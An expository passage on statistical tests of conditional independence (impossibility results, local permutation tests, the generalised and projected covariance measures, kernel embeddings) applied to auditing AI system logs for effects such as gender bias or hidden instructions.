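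Sutherland settled the question in September 2026. For any sequence of tests with pointwise asymptotic level α and any ε > 0, there is a conditionally dependent distribution for which the tests reject independence with limiting probability at most α + ε. If α is 5% and ε is 1%, the tests will detect that dependence at most about 6% of the time, even as the monitor collects more and more records.

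Sutherland's proof supposes that some test has a limiting power of at least 50% against every dependent distribution. She divides the range of Z into infinitely many intervals and starts with A and Y independent everywhere except in the first interval, where a coin toss links them as before. This distribution is dependent, so at some sample size n₁ the test rejects conditional independence about half the time or more. She then replaces the coin toss in that interval with the stripes, making them so fine that the rejection rate at n₁ hardly changes. The distribution is now conditionally independent, but at n₁ the test still rejects conditional independence about half the time.

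Next she introduces a coin toss in the second interval, but makes the interval so improbable that a sample of n₁ records would almost never include one from it, so the rejection rate at n₁ barely changes. The distribution is dependent again, so there must be a larger sample size n₂ at which the test rejects about half the time, and she again replaces the coin toss with fine stripes. Repeating this forever gives a single distribution with stripes in one interval after another. It is conditionally independent, but the false-alarm rate returns to about 50% at n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on, so the test does not have pointwise level 5%.

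There is also good news, which explains the "(Not Quite)" in spirit if not in wording: tests with pointwise level can have some power against everything. Sutherland defines a measure of dependence Δ between 0 and 1. It compares the joint probability of events involving A and Y with the product of their separate probabilities at each value of Z, and averages the gaps. Δ is zero exactly when A and Y are conditionally independent given Z. She estimates it by dividing the range of Z into cells that narrow as the data accumulate, and proves that the estimate converges to Δ for every distribution. The test then rejects at random, with probability

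α + (1 − α) min(1, estimated Δ / δ),

where δ is a threshold the monitor chooses. If A and Y are conditionally independent, the estimate goes to zero and the rejection probability goes to α. If Δ is at least δ, the rejection probability goes to 1. In between there is some power, but it may be very little. With α = 5% and δ = 0.1, a dependence of Δ = 0.02 leads to rejection 24% of the time in the limit, and Δ = 0.001 to rejection about 6% of the time.

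Lowering δ as the sample grows would make the test eventually detect every dependent distribution, but Sutherland's theorem implies that any test with this property has a false-alarm rate that keeps returning to nearly 100% for some conditionally independent distribution. Even with δ fixed, the guarantee is of limited use to a monitor with a finite set of logs. The estimate of Δ converges for each distribution, but no single rate holds for all distributions, so the monitor can't be sure at any sample size that the estimate is close to its limit.

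### Data measured to finite precision

The hidden-digit construction relies on digits that no instrument could record, but the problem remains when measurements have finite precision. Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements*, using tests that can accept the null hypothesis, reject it or suspend judgement. A test may accept or reject only if its verdict would stay the same under all sufficiently small changes to the data, so that a precise enough measurement can establish the verdict without recording infinitely many digits. They proved that no such test of conditional independence is consistent, which would require its probability of reaching the right verdict to approach 1 for each distribution taken separately as the sample grows. The theorem does not assume that the distributions have densities,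 but it does require every possible value of Z to have others arbitrarily close to it.

Their proof uses the weak topology, a looser notion of closeness than total variation distance. In this topology, a sequence of distributions converges to a limit if the average of every bounded continuous function converges to its average under the limit. Shifting all the data by a tiny amount is therefore a small change, though it can produce a large total variation distance.

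Conditionally independent distributions are dense in this topology, which means that some lie arbitrarily close to any given distribution. We can approximate any distribution by a long, finite list of records, then shift the values of Z slightly so that no two records share one. Each value of Z then occurs with only one A and one Y, so once Z is known, A adds no information about Y, and A and Y are conditionally independent given Z. For the same reason, a log in which no prompt occurs twice satisfies conditional independence if we treat it as a distribution in its own right.

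Dependent distributions are also dense, since mixing in an arbitrarily small amount of dependence breaks conditional independence. But the density of both sets does not by itself prove that no test works for every distribution. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a coin whose probability of heads is either a rational number or a rational number plus √2. Both sets are dense, yet a consistent test exists because one can work through two countable lists of possibilities. For conditional independence, they use the Baire category theorem, a result about complete spaces, to rule out a similar exception.

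They also discuss an example with normal distributions, in which nothing is hidden in distant digits. A and Y have variance 1 and correlation 1/2. Z has variance 2/k, and its covariance with each of them is 1/√k. For every k, Z accounts for the whole relation between A and Y, because their covariance given Z is 1/2 − (1/k)/(2/k) = 0. The correlation of Z with each of them is also the same for every k, about 0.71. But as k grows, Z varies less and less, and in the limit it is constant and A and Y are dependent given Z. A monitor whose instrument measures Z to a fixed precision would eventually see Z as constant, while the correlation between A and Y remained 1/2.

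Boeken and colleagues left open whether a consistent finite-precision test exists for distributions that have a density. Sutherland's theorem shows that no consistent test exists for these distributions, even if the test uses the data to unlimited precision.

### What follows for ordinary data

The theorem implies that a test with power against even one dependent distribution must exceed its level for some conditionally independent ones. It does not imply that any particular test gives wrong answers on any particular set of logs. The distributions that cause the failure may be too contrived to matter, since nobody expects the thirtieth decimal of a measurement to determine a model's output. Whether they are plausible in a given application depends on background knowledge. He et al. study the frequent false alarms of popular tests and attribute them to errors in estimating how A and Y vary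 with Z, rather than to hidden digits.

The overlooked detail of Z can also be more ordinary than the thirtieth decimal in the example of He and colleagues. Suppose a company tries out a revised help page (A) and an assistant that writes shorter answers (Y) on customers whose account numbers end in an odd digit. The page itself has no effect on answer length. The log records the account number as part of Z, and given that number, the page and the length are independent. A monitor who treats account numbers as meaningless and compares customers with similar requests will find that answers are much shorter when the new page is present, because the last digit determines which page and which assistant each customer gets.

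This also means the company can always respond to a finding based on logs alone by claiming that the apparent dependence comes from some detail of Z that the test overlooked. Without further assumptions, no amount of recorded data can refute that claim. A re-run could, because it would change the page while keeping the account number and everything else in Z fixed. Shah and Peters point out that the theorem does not apply to a monitor who knows the distribution of A given Z. A monitor who chooses A at random knows that distribution.

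Prompts are discrete, as is every number stored in a computer, so a theorem about continuous Z does not strictly apply to them. Valid tests with power exist for discrete Z, but they need values of Z to repeat, and long prompts hardly ever do.

The remaining option is to assume that similar values of Z lead to similar behaviour. Continuity alone is not enough, because Sutherland's theorem still holds if the test has to keep its level only for distributions that have a continuous density and under which the distribution of A and Y changes continuously with Z. Stripes can fade gradually into one another and still be too fine for any given test to detect. A useful assumption has to limit how fast the distribution of A or of Y can change with Z, and the monitor has to fix that limit before looking for dependence. Boeken and colleagues prove that a consistent test with a uniform bound on false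 alarms then exists if Z consists of finitely many numbers.

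## What repeated or similar prompts make possible

Text is discrete, so Shah and Peters's theorem about continuous Z leaves open whether a valid test could have power on logs of prompts. Kim and colleagues proved a bound for any kind of Z that depends on how often its values repeat. Let n be the number of records, and let ρ be the probability that J independent draws of Z are all different, where J is any whole number of at least n(n − 1). If a test's false-alarm rate is at most α for every conditionally independent distribution with discrete Z, then against every dependent distribution

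power ≤ αρ + (1 − ρ) + n(n − 1)/J.

The bound holds for every permitted J, so we can choose the J that makes the right side smallest. The monitor does not collect J records. A larger J shrinks the last term but makes a repeat more likely, which lowers ρ.

Suppose a monitor runs a 5% test on 1,000 records whose prompts are spread evenly over 10¹⁸ possibilities. That is not many for text, since six words from a list of 1,000 already give that many sequences. With J = 10⁸, the probability of a repeat among the J draws is at most 0.5%, so ρ is at least 0.995. The power of any valid test is then at most 0.05 × 0.995 + 0.005 + 0.010, or about 6.5%, however strong the dependence is, even if the output is always a copy of A. A test that ignored the data would achieve 5%.

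### The ghost sample

The proof starts with a ghost sample, Kim and colleagues' term for an imaginary list of J records drawn from the real, dependent distribution. It then compares two ways of drawing the monitor's n records from this list.

We first draw n records at random without replacement. These are independent records from the real distribution, so the test's rejection rate on them is its power.

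When records are drawn with replacement, the list itself acts as the distribution. If no two records on the list share a prompt, A and Y are conditionally independent given Z, so a valid test rejects with probability at most α.

The two procedures differ only if the second one draws some record twice, which happens with probability at most n(n − 1)/J. So when all J prompts are different, the power exceeds α by at most n(n − 1)/J. Some prompts are repeated with probability 1 − ρ, and in that case the proof assumes the worst, that the test always rejects.

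For evenly spread prompts, the upper bound on power falls to α if the number of possible prompts grows much faster than n⁴. The bound barely limits power for smaller sets, but Kim and colleagues ran a simulation with only 10 to 120 values of Z and found that shuffling within groups still lost power quickly as the number of values rose, even though A and Y were always equal.

Sutherland proved that, for discrete Z, tests that treat each value of Z separately can keep their level at every sample size and eventually detect every dependence. This can take an enormous number of records. Kim and colleagues study a statistic that uses only values of Z that occur at least four times. If A and Y have few possible values, it reliably detects a dependence of a given size once n is a large enough multiple of the number of prompts raised to the power 7/8. For 10¹⁸ prompts, that is a multiple of about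 6 × 10¹⁵ records.

In real traffic, some prompts are much more common than others. If a single greeting makes up a thousandth of all traffic, 10⁸ draws are almost certain to contain repeats, and the bound no longer limits anything. But repeats of the greeting don't help the monitor tell whether a hidden instruction changes the answer to a request that occurs only once.

### Letting similar records stand in for repeats

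Testing becomes possible under a smoothness assumption, meaning that similar values of Z give similar distributions of A and of Y. A common version is a Lipschitz condition: when Z changes from z to z′, the distributions of A and Y each change by at most L times the distance between z and z′. The monitor has to choose L, a distance measure for prompts, and a distance measure for distributions (such as total variation).

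If the distributions did not change with Z at all, the monitor could shuffle A freely among all records. If they change slowly, shuffling among records with similar Z should be nearly as good. The local permutation test does this in four steps:

1. Divide the range of Z into bins.
2. Compute a statistic that measures how strongly A and Y are related within the bins.
3. Shuffle the values of Y among the records in each bin, recompute the statistic, and repeat many times.
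4. Compute the p-value as in any permutation test.

If A and Y both change with Z inside a bin, they can appear related even when A has no effect on Y. Suppose Z is the length of a request. Longer requests are more likely to come with an attached document (A) and to get a long answer (Y), but the document has no effect on the answer. In one bin, the probability of each rises steadily from 40% to 60% as requests get longer. Each has an overall probability of 50% in that bin, so if they were unrelated, they would occur together 25% of the time. They occur together 25.33% of the time because both are more common at the long end of the bin.

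With 100 records in the bin, random variation in this share is about 2.5 percentage points, so the excess of 0.33 points is too small to detect. With 100,000 records, the variation falls to about 0.08 points, and the test will nearly always reject even though A and Y are independent given the exact length. Collecting more data therefore makes false alarms more likely unless the monitor also narrows the bins.

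### How wide the bins can be

In this example, the false association grows with the square of the bin width h, while random variation shrinks like 1/√n. Kim and colleagues prove a general bound of the same form. If smoothness holds in Hellinger distance, which is more sensitive than total variation to rare outcomes, the false-alarm rate exceeds α by at most a constant times √n L²h². If smoothness holds only in total variation, the excess is at most a constant times √n Lh. They also show that these rates cannot be improved in general, because when √n h² (or √n h in the second case) grows without limit, the false-alarm rate approaches 100% for some statistic and some smooth, conditionally independent distribution.

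Narrow bins control false alarms but leave fewer records to compare, and a bin with one record contributes nothing. In *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing*, Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020) worked out the best achievable power under smoothness, measured by how far a dependent distribution must be from every conditionally independent one, in total variation, before some test can detect it reliably. A test is reliable if its worst false-alarm rate and worst rate of missed dependence add up to at most 1/3.

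Their answer covers the case where A, Y and Z are single numbers and Z lies between 0 and 1. If A and Y each have a fixed number of possible values, the smallest detectable distance shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), so detecting a dependence half as large takes about 5.7 times as many records. If A and Y are continuous, the rate is n^(−2s/(5s+2)), where s measures how smooth their joint density is. With s = 1, halving the smallest detectable distance takes about 11 times as many records. These rates are minimax, meaning no test can improve on them in the worst case. Kim and colleagues note that tight rates are known only when Z has one or two dimensions.

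The detectable distance also depends on the number of possible outputs. If A and Y have ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ possible values, the distance is at least of order (ℓ₁ℓ₂)^(1/5)/n^(2/5). A monitor who sorts outputs into 1,000 categories instead of two therefore needs roughly 22 times as many records to guarantee detection at the same distance.

Tests that achieve the n^(−2/5) rate use about n^(2/5) bins, which is about 40 for 10,000 records, ignoring constants. Controlling false alarms takes more than 10 bins under Hellinger smoothness, so 40 is enough. But it takes more than 100 under total variation smoothness, so the binning that is best for power may be too coarse for the shuffling to be valid.

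Kim and colleagues' remedy is to compute the statistic on wide bins but shuffle only within narrower bins inside them. In a simulation with 100 records, they split each of seven wide bins into seven narrow ones and made the distributions of A and Y fluctuate more and more rapidly with Z. False alarms rose much more slowly than with a single set of bins, and in a companion simulation the test lost little power.

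### Bins chosen from the data

Fixed bins perform worst when nearly all the records fall into one bin. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence: an adaptive binning perspective* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) lets the monitor choose the bins after seeing the values of Z, as long as the choice ignores A and Y. The bins can hold as few as two records, in which case the test pairs each record with a close neighbour and randomly swaps their values of A.

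For pairs, they prove that the false-alarm rate is at most α plus

4 × the sum over pairs of (change in the distribution of A) × (change in the distribution of Y),

where each change is the total variation distance between the two records' distributions. Suppose a monitor forms 500 pairs from 1,000 records, and within each pair both distributions differ by half a percentage point. The excess is at most 4 × 500 × 0.005 × 0.005, or 5 points, so a nominal 5% test has a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. Pairs have to be very similar for the guarantee to be worth much. But because the bound multiplies the two changes, it is enough for one of them to be small. If the distribution of A is the same for both records in every pair, the excess is zero, however erratically the output varies.

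The test loses little power with such small bins. Chen and colleagues compared it with an ideal test that uses the true distributions, in a model where A and Y are each a function of Z plus normal noise, part of which is shared. When the dependence is weak, bins of size m give √((m − 1)/m) of the ideal test's signal-to-noise ratio. That is 71% for pairs, equivalent to losing half the data, and 91% for bins of six. In their simulations, bins of six had nearly the power of the ideal test. Larger bins could add little power, and with small samples the largest bins produced false alarms almost every time.

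Their method still needs a smoothness assumption. Its guarantee requires the product of changes between neighbours, summed over all pairs, to be small. When Z is a single number, the average product goes to zero as data accumulate, for essentially any distribution. But Chen and colleagues prove that it can do so arbitrarily slowly, so the sum may not be small.

### Testing the smoothness assumption

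Boeken and colleagues use a more general condition called equicontinuity. For every tolerance there must be a distance such that, whenever two values of Z are closer than that distance, the distributions of A given those values differ by less than the tolerance. The same distance has to work for every distribution the monitor's assumptions allow. It is enough for the condition to hold for either A or Y.

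They also argue that a monitor can test this condition, which makes the resulting test of conditional independence "in a precise sense, assumption-free". Their argument uses a general theorem that a consistent finite-precision test with a uniform bound on false alarms exists exactly when the null hypothesis is closed, meaning it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. The distributions that satisfy equicontinuity form a closed set, so a monitor can take equicontinuity as the null hypothesis, limit how often the test wrongly rejects it, and be sure of eventually detecting any given violation.

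The word "eventually" matters because the chance of wrongly accepting smoothness has no uniform bound. By the same theorem, such a bound would require the violations to form a closed set as well, and they do not. Sutherland's striped distributions violate the condition once the stripes are fine enough, yet they converge to the coin toss, under which the distribution of A does not change with Z. So at any sample size, some striped distribution will usually pass the smoothness check, and a powerful independence test will then detect a dependence that does not exist. The check therefore can't confirm smoothness from a fixed set of logs. It can refute smoothness, but the monitor still can't determine from that whether A and Y are conditionally independent.

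### Whether prompts are smooth

Small changes in wording often have large effects. "Send the invoice" and "Do not send the invoice" differ by two words, but an agent should do opposite things. If Y is whether the agent sends the invoice, the total variation distance between the distributions of Y under the two prompts is close to 1, the largest possible value. A Lipschitz constant large enough to allow this at a distance of two words places no limit on how much the distributions can differ for prompts two or more words apart. A monitor could use a distance measure that places these two requests far apart, but the measure would have to do the same for every such reversal, including those nobody has thought of.

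Let A be whether the page the agent reads contains a hidden instruction. Chen and colleagues' bound multiplies the change in the output between two paired requests by the change in the probability of A, so a pair adds little if either change is small. The probability of a hidden instruction may hardly depend on whether the user wrote "not", even though the output does. Suppose the output reverses completely in five of the monitor's 500 pairs, and the probability of a hidden instruction differs by 0.25 percentage points between the two requests in each. These five pairs add at most 4 × 5 × 1 × 0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, to the false-alarm rate. It is therefore often more useful to ask whether the probability of A varies smoothly with the prompt than whether the model's output does.

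This fails when the same small detail affects both, as in the earlier help page example, where the last digit of a customer's account number determined the page and the version of the assistant. If the monitor pairs customers with consecutive account numbers, every pair has one customer who got the new page and a short answer, and one who got the old page and a long answer. With ten pairs, only one of the 1,024 possible combinations of swaps produces an association as strong as the observed one, so the p-value is about 0.001 even though the page has no effect.

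Dimension remains an obstacle even if prompts are smooth. Suppose ten numbers describe each prompt, and the monitor divides the range of each into ten intervals, giving 10¹⁰ bins. If a million records fell into these bins uniformly at random, only about 50 pairs would share a bin, so the test could use almost none of the data.

Adaptive pairing uses every record, but the paired records become less similar as the number of dimensions grows. For n records spread evenly over d dimensions, neighbours are typically about n^(−1/d) apart. If the distributions of A and Y both satisfy a Lipschitz condition, the excess in Chen and colleagues' bound is then of order n × n^(−2/d), which goes to zero only when d = 1. By the same calculation, the excess in their sharper bound for statistics that add up a score from each bin goes to zero for up to three dimensions, but a prompt embedding usually has hundreds.

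Actual prompts are spread unevenly across those dimensions, which helps more in some systems than in others. If an employer sends every résumé to the model with the same instructions and a form with a few fields, most records will have close neighbours. In the logs of a general-purpose assistant, the nearest neighbour of a long request may be about a different subject.

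## Tests that compare regression residuals

When few records have a close neighbour, a monitor can instead use all the logs to learn how A and Y vary with Z. It fits one regression that estimates the average of A for each value of Z, and another that does the same for Y. Each regression can be anything from a straight line to a neural network, and its residual is the actual value minus the prediction. If A and Y are independent given Z, the residuals for A should be unrelated to the residuals for Y.

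### The generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters built a test on this idea, the generalised covariance measure (GCM). It works on single numbers, including yes-or-no variables coded as 1 and 0, and has four steps:

1. Regress A on Z to get a prediction f̂(z).
2. Regress Y on Z to get a prediction ĝ(z).
3. For each record i, multiply the two residuals: Rᵢ = (aᵢ − f̂(zᵢ)) (yᵢ − ĝ(zᵢ)).
4. Divide the average product by its standard error.

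The result is

T = √n · R̄ / s,

where R̄ is the average of the n products and s is their standard deviation. If A and Y are conditionally independent and the regressions are accurate enough, T has approximately a standard normal distribution. A 5% test then rejects when T is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Suppose A is 1 for women and 0 for men. The regressions use the rest of an applicant's résumé to estimate a 0.3 probability that the applicant is a woman and to predict that the model will give a rating of 70. The applicant is a woman, and the model rates her 64. The residuals are 0.7 and −6, and their product is −4.2. One negative product means little, but if the average product across applicants is well below zero, the model tends to rate women lower than men with similar résumés.

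The test uses the standard deviation of the products because A and Y can both be noisy at the same values of Z. Suppose Z is standard normal, and A and Y each equal Z times their own independent standard normal noise. A and Y are independent given Z, but both scatter widely when Z is far from zero. The usual test of partial correlation, which multiplies the standard deviations of the two sets of residuals, would set s to 1. The correct value is √3, or about 1.73, so that test would give false alarms about 26% of the time. Testing whether the residuals are fully independent also fails here, because large residuals in A tend to occur with large residuals in Y.

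### Why the two errors multiply

Let f(z) and g(z) be the true averages of A and Y given Z. Each residual is then noise plus a regression error. Write ε and ξ for the noise in A and Y, and d = f(z) − f̂(z) and e = g(z) − ĝ(z) for the errors. The product of the residuals is

(ε + d)(ξ + e) = εξ + εe + ξd + de.

Under the null hypothesis, the average of εξ is zero apart from chance, and this term gives T its normal distribution. The two middle terms multiply noise by an error. The noise still averages out, so these terms contribute little if the errors are small. The last term contains no noise and need not average out. It shifts T by about √n times the average of de, divided by s.

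By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of de is at most √(M_A × M_Y), where M_A and M_Y are the mean squared errors of the two regressions, measured against the true averages. The shift therefore disappears in large samples if M_A × M_Y shrinks faster than 1/n.

Each regression can therefore converge fairly slowly. It is enough for both mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/√n, which is 0.01 at 10,000 records, and a more accurate regression for A can make up for a less accurate one for Y. If Z is a single number in a fixed range and f and g satisfy a Lipschitz condition, the errors of standard methods shrink at the rate n^(−2/3), which is fast enough.

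The requirement gets harder to meet as Z includes more numbers. Shah and Peters note that if Z consists of d numbers, at least one of f and g needs a smoothness of d/2 or more, where smoothness is roughly the number of derivatives a function has. For an embedding of 500 numbers, that means at least 250 derivatives. Simple structure can replace smoothness, for example if f and g are linear and depend on only a few of the 500 numbers.

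A different formula would not remove the problem. The GCM's target is the average covariance of A and Y given Z. *The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation* (2023) proves lower bounds on the error of any estimate of this quantity from black-box regressions, and gives matching upper bounds. Some estimators need less smoothness, but they are considerably more complicated.

### When both regressions miss the same thing

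Suppose an assistant's logs record the length of the attached document (A) and the length of the answer (Y), and the document has no effect on the answer's length. Half of the requests contain a table. These requests tend to have longer documents and longer answers, but neither regression takes tables into account. We scale A and Y so that each has a noise standard deviation of 1, and suppose that both predictions are then 0.1 too low for requests with a table and 0.1 too high for the others. The two errors always have the same sign, so their product is 0.01 for every record, and T shifts by about √n × 0.01.

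| Records | Shift in T | False alarms of a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 3.16 | 89% |

With a million records, the shift would be 10 and a typical p-value about 10⁻²³. More data would strengthen the apparent evidence for a dependence that does not exist.

More records help only if the regressions also improve. They cannot improve if the numbers that represent each request don't encode whether it contains a table. As He and colleagues warn, training the regressions on separate data doesn't solve this, because both can still fail to account for tables. The errors do no harm if they are unrelated, for example if one regression fails to account for tables and the other fails to account for an equally common feature that occurs independently of them. It also helps if one regression is much more accurate. If the error for A were 0.01 instead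 of 0.1, the false-alarm rate at 100,000 records would be about 6%.

In a simulation, Shah and Peters found a null distribution that broke the GCM at each sample size they tried. Z was standard normal, and A and Y each equalled

exp(−Z²/2) sin(cZ)

plus their own independent noise. A and Y are conditionally independent for every c, but a larger c makes the wave oscillate faster and so harder to learn. The regressions used boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. With 100 records, c = 6 pushed the false-alarm rate above 5%. With 1,000 records it took c = 12, and with 10,000 it took c = 18. When the trees can't follow the wave, both sets of residuals contain the same leftover part of it, and the products come out positive on average.

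The GCM's guarantee also requires both A and Y to have noise once Z is known, and a language model's output may have none. Suppose the model always gives the same output for the same input, and Z is all of the input except A. If Y is independent of A given Z, then Z determines Y, so ξ is zero and the residuals of Y are only regression error. In the table example, s would then shrink along with that error, and the shift would be √n × 0.1 rather than √n × 0.01. The false-alarm rate would reach 89% at 1,000 records instead of 100,000, and a better regression for Y would not help unless it was perfect.

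### Dependence that averages to zero

The GCM can detect dependence only if the average covariance of the residuals is not zero. In the earlier example, a model favours men among managers and women among non-managers. Suppose the two groups are equally large, each is half women, and the model recommends 60% of the favoured gender and 40% of the other. With A equal to 1 for women, the average product of residuals is −0.05 among managers and +0.05 among non-managers. The overall average is zero, so the GCM rejects about 5% of the time, however many records there are.

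In *The Weighted Generalised Covariance Measure*, Scheidegger, Hörrmann and Bühlmann (2021) multiply each product by a weight w(z) before averaging. With a weight of −1 for managers and +1 for non-managers, the average becomes 0.05, and T is about 4 for 400 records.

The monitor usually doesn't know the right weights in advance. Scheidegger and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to set aside some of the records, regress the products of their residuals on Z, and use the sign of the prediction as the weight for each remaining record. The weights have to come from separate records because otherwise the monitor could weight each product by its own sign, which would make every term positive even under independence.

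The other solution is to compute T for several fixed weights and take the largest absolute value. Their experiments used a constant weight and, for each number in Z, seven weights that switch from −1 to +1 at different points. The threshold comes from simulating the largest of a set of normal variables with the same correlations as the statistics. For an embedding of 500 numbers, this choice of weights would give 3,501 of them, and testing so many can reduce the test's power. When A or Y consists of several numbers, Shah and Peters similarly take the largest of several statistics, one for each pairing of a number in A with one in Y.

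If A and Y are both yes-or-no variables, such as whether a page contained a hidden instruction and whether the agent visited a certain website, they are conditionally independent exactly when their covariance is zero at almost every value of Z. The weighted test with estimated weights can then eventually detect any dependence, provided that the regressions are good enough and the estimated signs become accurate. The cost is lower power where the plain GCM already works. In a simulation with 200 records, the GCM had the most power when A's effect on Y was nearly linear. When the effect was quadratic, its power fell to the 5% level, while both weighted versions still had considerable power. (*A general framework for the analysis of kernel-based tests* (2022) extends the weighted GCM with kernels, which the next section covers.)

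### Testing whether the mean changes

Weights do not help if the covariance is zero at every value of Z. Suppose A measures the tone of a request, from hostile (negative) to friendly (positive), and the model writes longer answers at both extremes. If Y = A² + noise, and A, Z and the noise are independent and standard normal, then A and Y have zero covariance at every z, even though A helps predict Y. The GCM would detect the dependence if it used A² in place of A.

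Lundborg, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing*, let the data choose the replacement. Their test, the projected covariance measure (PCM), targets a null hypothesis called conditional mean independence:

E(Y | A, Z) = E(Y | Z).

This says that knowing A does not change the average of Y once Z is known. It holds exactly when the residuals from regressing Y on Z are uncorrelated with every function of A and Z whose square has a finite average. The PCM looks for a function that would reveal a correlation, then tests it on fresh records:

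1. Split the records into two halves.
2. On the first half, regress Y on A and Z together. Regress the resulting predictions on Z, and subtract. The difference, ĥ(a, z), estimates how much learning A changes the prediction of Y. If it is negatively related to what Z leaves unexplained in Y, flip its sign.
3. Still on the first half, estimate how noisy Y is at each combination of A and Z, and divide ĥ by that variance. This gives less weight to places where Y is hard to predict.
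4. On the second half, apply the GCM with this function in place of A. Reject only if T is large and positive (above 1.645 for a 5% test), because the function was built to make T positive if there is dependence.

In the example of tone, step 2 should give roughly A² − 1.

If the null hypothesis is true, step 2 has no dependence to detect, so ĥ is close to zero, and so are the average product and its standard deviation. Their ratio, T, could then be erratic, but Lundborg and colleagues use a linear model to show why it need not be. In this model, ĥ is a small coefficient times A plus a function of Z. The coefficient multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of T, so its size cancels. Only its sign remains, and because the sign comes from the other half of the data, T is still approximately normal.

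Different random splits of the data can give different verdicts, so a monitor could keep splitting until the test gave a favorable one. Lundborg and colleagues recommend averaging T over several splits and keeping the same threshold, which usually keeps the false alarm rate below 5%. A threshold about 25% higher would guarantee a rate of at most 5% in large samples, but they found it very conservative.

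The PCM's main assumption is again about a product of errors. On the second half of the data, the mean squared errors of the two regressions on Z must both go to zero, and their product must shrink faster than 1/n. The error for the chosen function is measured relative to the variance of its residuals, since the function may be tiny. The variance of Y given A and Z must be bounded, some noise must remain in Y, extreme products of residuals must be rare, and the chosen function must vary with A. Inaccuracy in the regression of Y on A and Z mainly reduces the test's power and does not make the test invalid.

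A more obvious approach is to compare how well two models predict Y on separate records, one with access to A and one without. Lundborg and colleagues explain that this loses power because each model's accuracy is itself uncertain. To be detected, the improvement in mean squared error has to be larger than order 1/√n, even in a linear model where the PCM can detect improvements of order 1/n. At 10,000 records, ignoring constants, these thresholds are 0.01 and 0.0001.

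In simulations with random forest regressions and 10,000 to 40,000 records, the averaged PCM kept its false alarm rate at the chosen level. The GCM and its weighted versions gave too many false alarms, though fewer as the sample grew. When Y depended on A, only the PCM had good power in all three settings, including one where A and Y had zero covariance at every z.

The PCM tests only whether the mean changes, so its power is about 5% in the earlier case where men's and women's salary estimates differ in spread but not in average. If Y is a yes-or-no variable, testing the mean is enough because the mean determines the whole distribution. For other outputs, a monitor can test a transformed Y, such as whether the estimate exceeds $90,000. Lundborg and colleagues point out that A and Y are conditionally independent if A does not affect the mean of any increasing or decreasing function of Y,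 but a monitor can check only some of these functions and must correct for running several tests. A summary has no mean, so Simnacher and colleagues apply the PCM to summaries by testing whether the summary helps to predict the speaker's gender or party.

The impossibility theorem also applies to tests of conditional mean independence. Every distribution that satisfies conditional independence also satisfies conditional mean independence, so a valid test of conditional mean independence is also a valid test of conditional independence. By the theorem, such a test has no power if the data have a density.

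### What an auditor has to argue

An auditor who reports a p-value from one of these tests is also claiming that the regressions are accurate enough for the number of records. To keep a GCM's false-alarm rate at about 6%, the shift in T must stay below roughly 0.3. If the two regressions make the same errors, the typical error of each must be below about 0.055 noise standard deviations at 10,000 records, and below about 0.017 at a million.

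The auditor cannot establish this by checking predictions on new records, because the mean squared prediction error is the noise variance plus the mean squared regression error, and the auditor doesn't know either one separately. In the table example, the mean squared prediction error would be 1.01 for both regressions. A perfect regression on data with a noise variance of 1.01 would give the same number.

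In *Assumption-lean falsification tests of rate double-robustness of double-machine-learning estimators*, Liu, Mukherjee and Robins (2023) study the same product condition for confidence intervals, such as those around the effect of a treatment. Their test can sometimes refute the claim that the product is small enough, without assuming that the true functions are smooth or simple. They explain that no such test can detect every violation, even with unlimited data, so passing it is not meaningful evidence that the claim is true. Failing it removes the auditor's justification for the p-value but does not prove the p-value wrong, because two large errors may be unrelated and cancel out. Liu and colleagues apply this reasoning to analysts who only cite the general theorem, since those analysts rely on the product condition whether or not they discuss it.

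The auditor therefore has to argue from knowledge of the system. An auditor might know that a hiring model receives a form with six fields, that the regressions use all six, and that no other feature of the application could affect both A and Y. If the auditor set A at random, f is known exactly and has no regression error. With logs alone, the auditor can look for specific omissions. In the table example, the residuals of Y have a correlation of about 0.1 with the presence of a table. An auditor could usually detect this in 1,000 records, but only if they thought to check for tables.

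The size of the association matters as well as the p-value. If the residuals of A and Y have a correlation of 0.01, a shared feature that accounts for 1% of the variance in each is enough to explain it. To explain a correlation of 0.3, the missed feature would have to account for about 30% of the variance in each, or more in one if it accounts for less in the other. A company that disputes a finding of 0.3 would have to identify an overlooked feature that strong. Such a feature can exist, as with the account numbers whose last digit determined both the help page and the assistant, but the company would know about it and could show how it worked.

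## Kernel tests and their false alarms

The GCM misses dependence that averages to zero, and the PCM misses dependence that leaves the average of Y unchanged. Kernel tests can in principle detect any form of dependence. They compare records two at a time and check whether pairs that are unexpectedly similar in A are also unexpectedly similar in Y.

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two values are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

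k(y, y′) = exp(−(y − y′)² / 2ℓ²),

which equals 1 when the values are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width ℓ determines how quickly it falls. With a width of $5,000, salary estimates of $80,000 and $85,000 have a similarity of 0.61, and estimates of $80,000 and $100,000 have a similarity of 0.0003. The linear kernel is just the product y × y′. Kernels also exist for texts and images, so A, Y and Z need not be numbers.

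### Predicting a whole distribution

An ordinary regression of Y on Z predicts the average of Y. A conditional mean embedding predicts how similar Y will be, on average, to every possible reference value y:

μ(y | z) = E[k(Y, y) | Z = z].

The model whose salary estimates average $80,000 for both men and women spreads them twice as widely for women. If the estimates are normally distributed, with standard deviations of $5,000 for men and $10,000 for women, then with the same kernel width as before, the average similarity to $80,000 is 0.71 for men and 0.45 for women. The embeddings differ even though the average estimates are equal. With a Gaussian kernel, the full curve of similarities determines the distribution.

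The usual way to estimate the embedding is kernel ridge regression. It predicts the curve for a new z by combining the curves of the training records, with weights that depend on how similar their Z is to z. A penalty keeps the weights from fitting noise, but it also biases the prediction.

This can work where shuffling among similar prompts has no guarantee. Suppose a model always gives the same output for the same input, and a small change in the prompt moves its estimate from $80,000 to $80,100. The total variation distance between the two output distributions is 1, the maximum, so the bounds of Kim and colleagues are useless. The distance between the two embeddings is only 0.02, out of a possible 1.41. Embeddings may therefore be learnable even when the distributions are not smooth in total variation, as He and colleagues point out.

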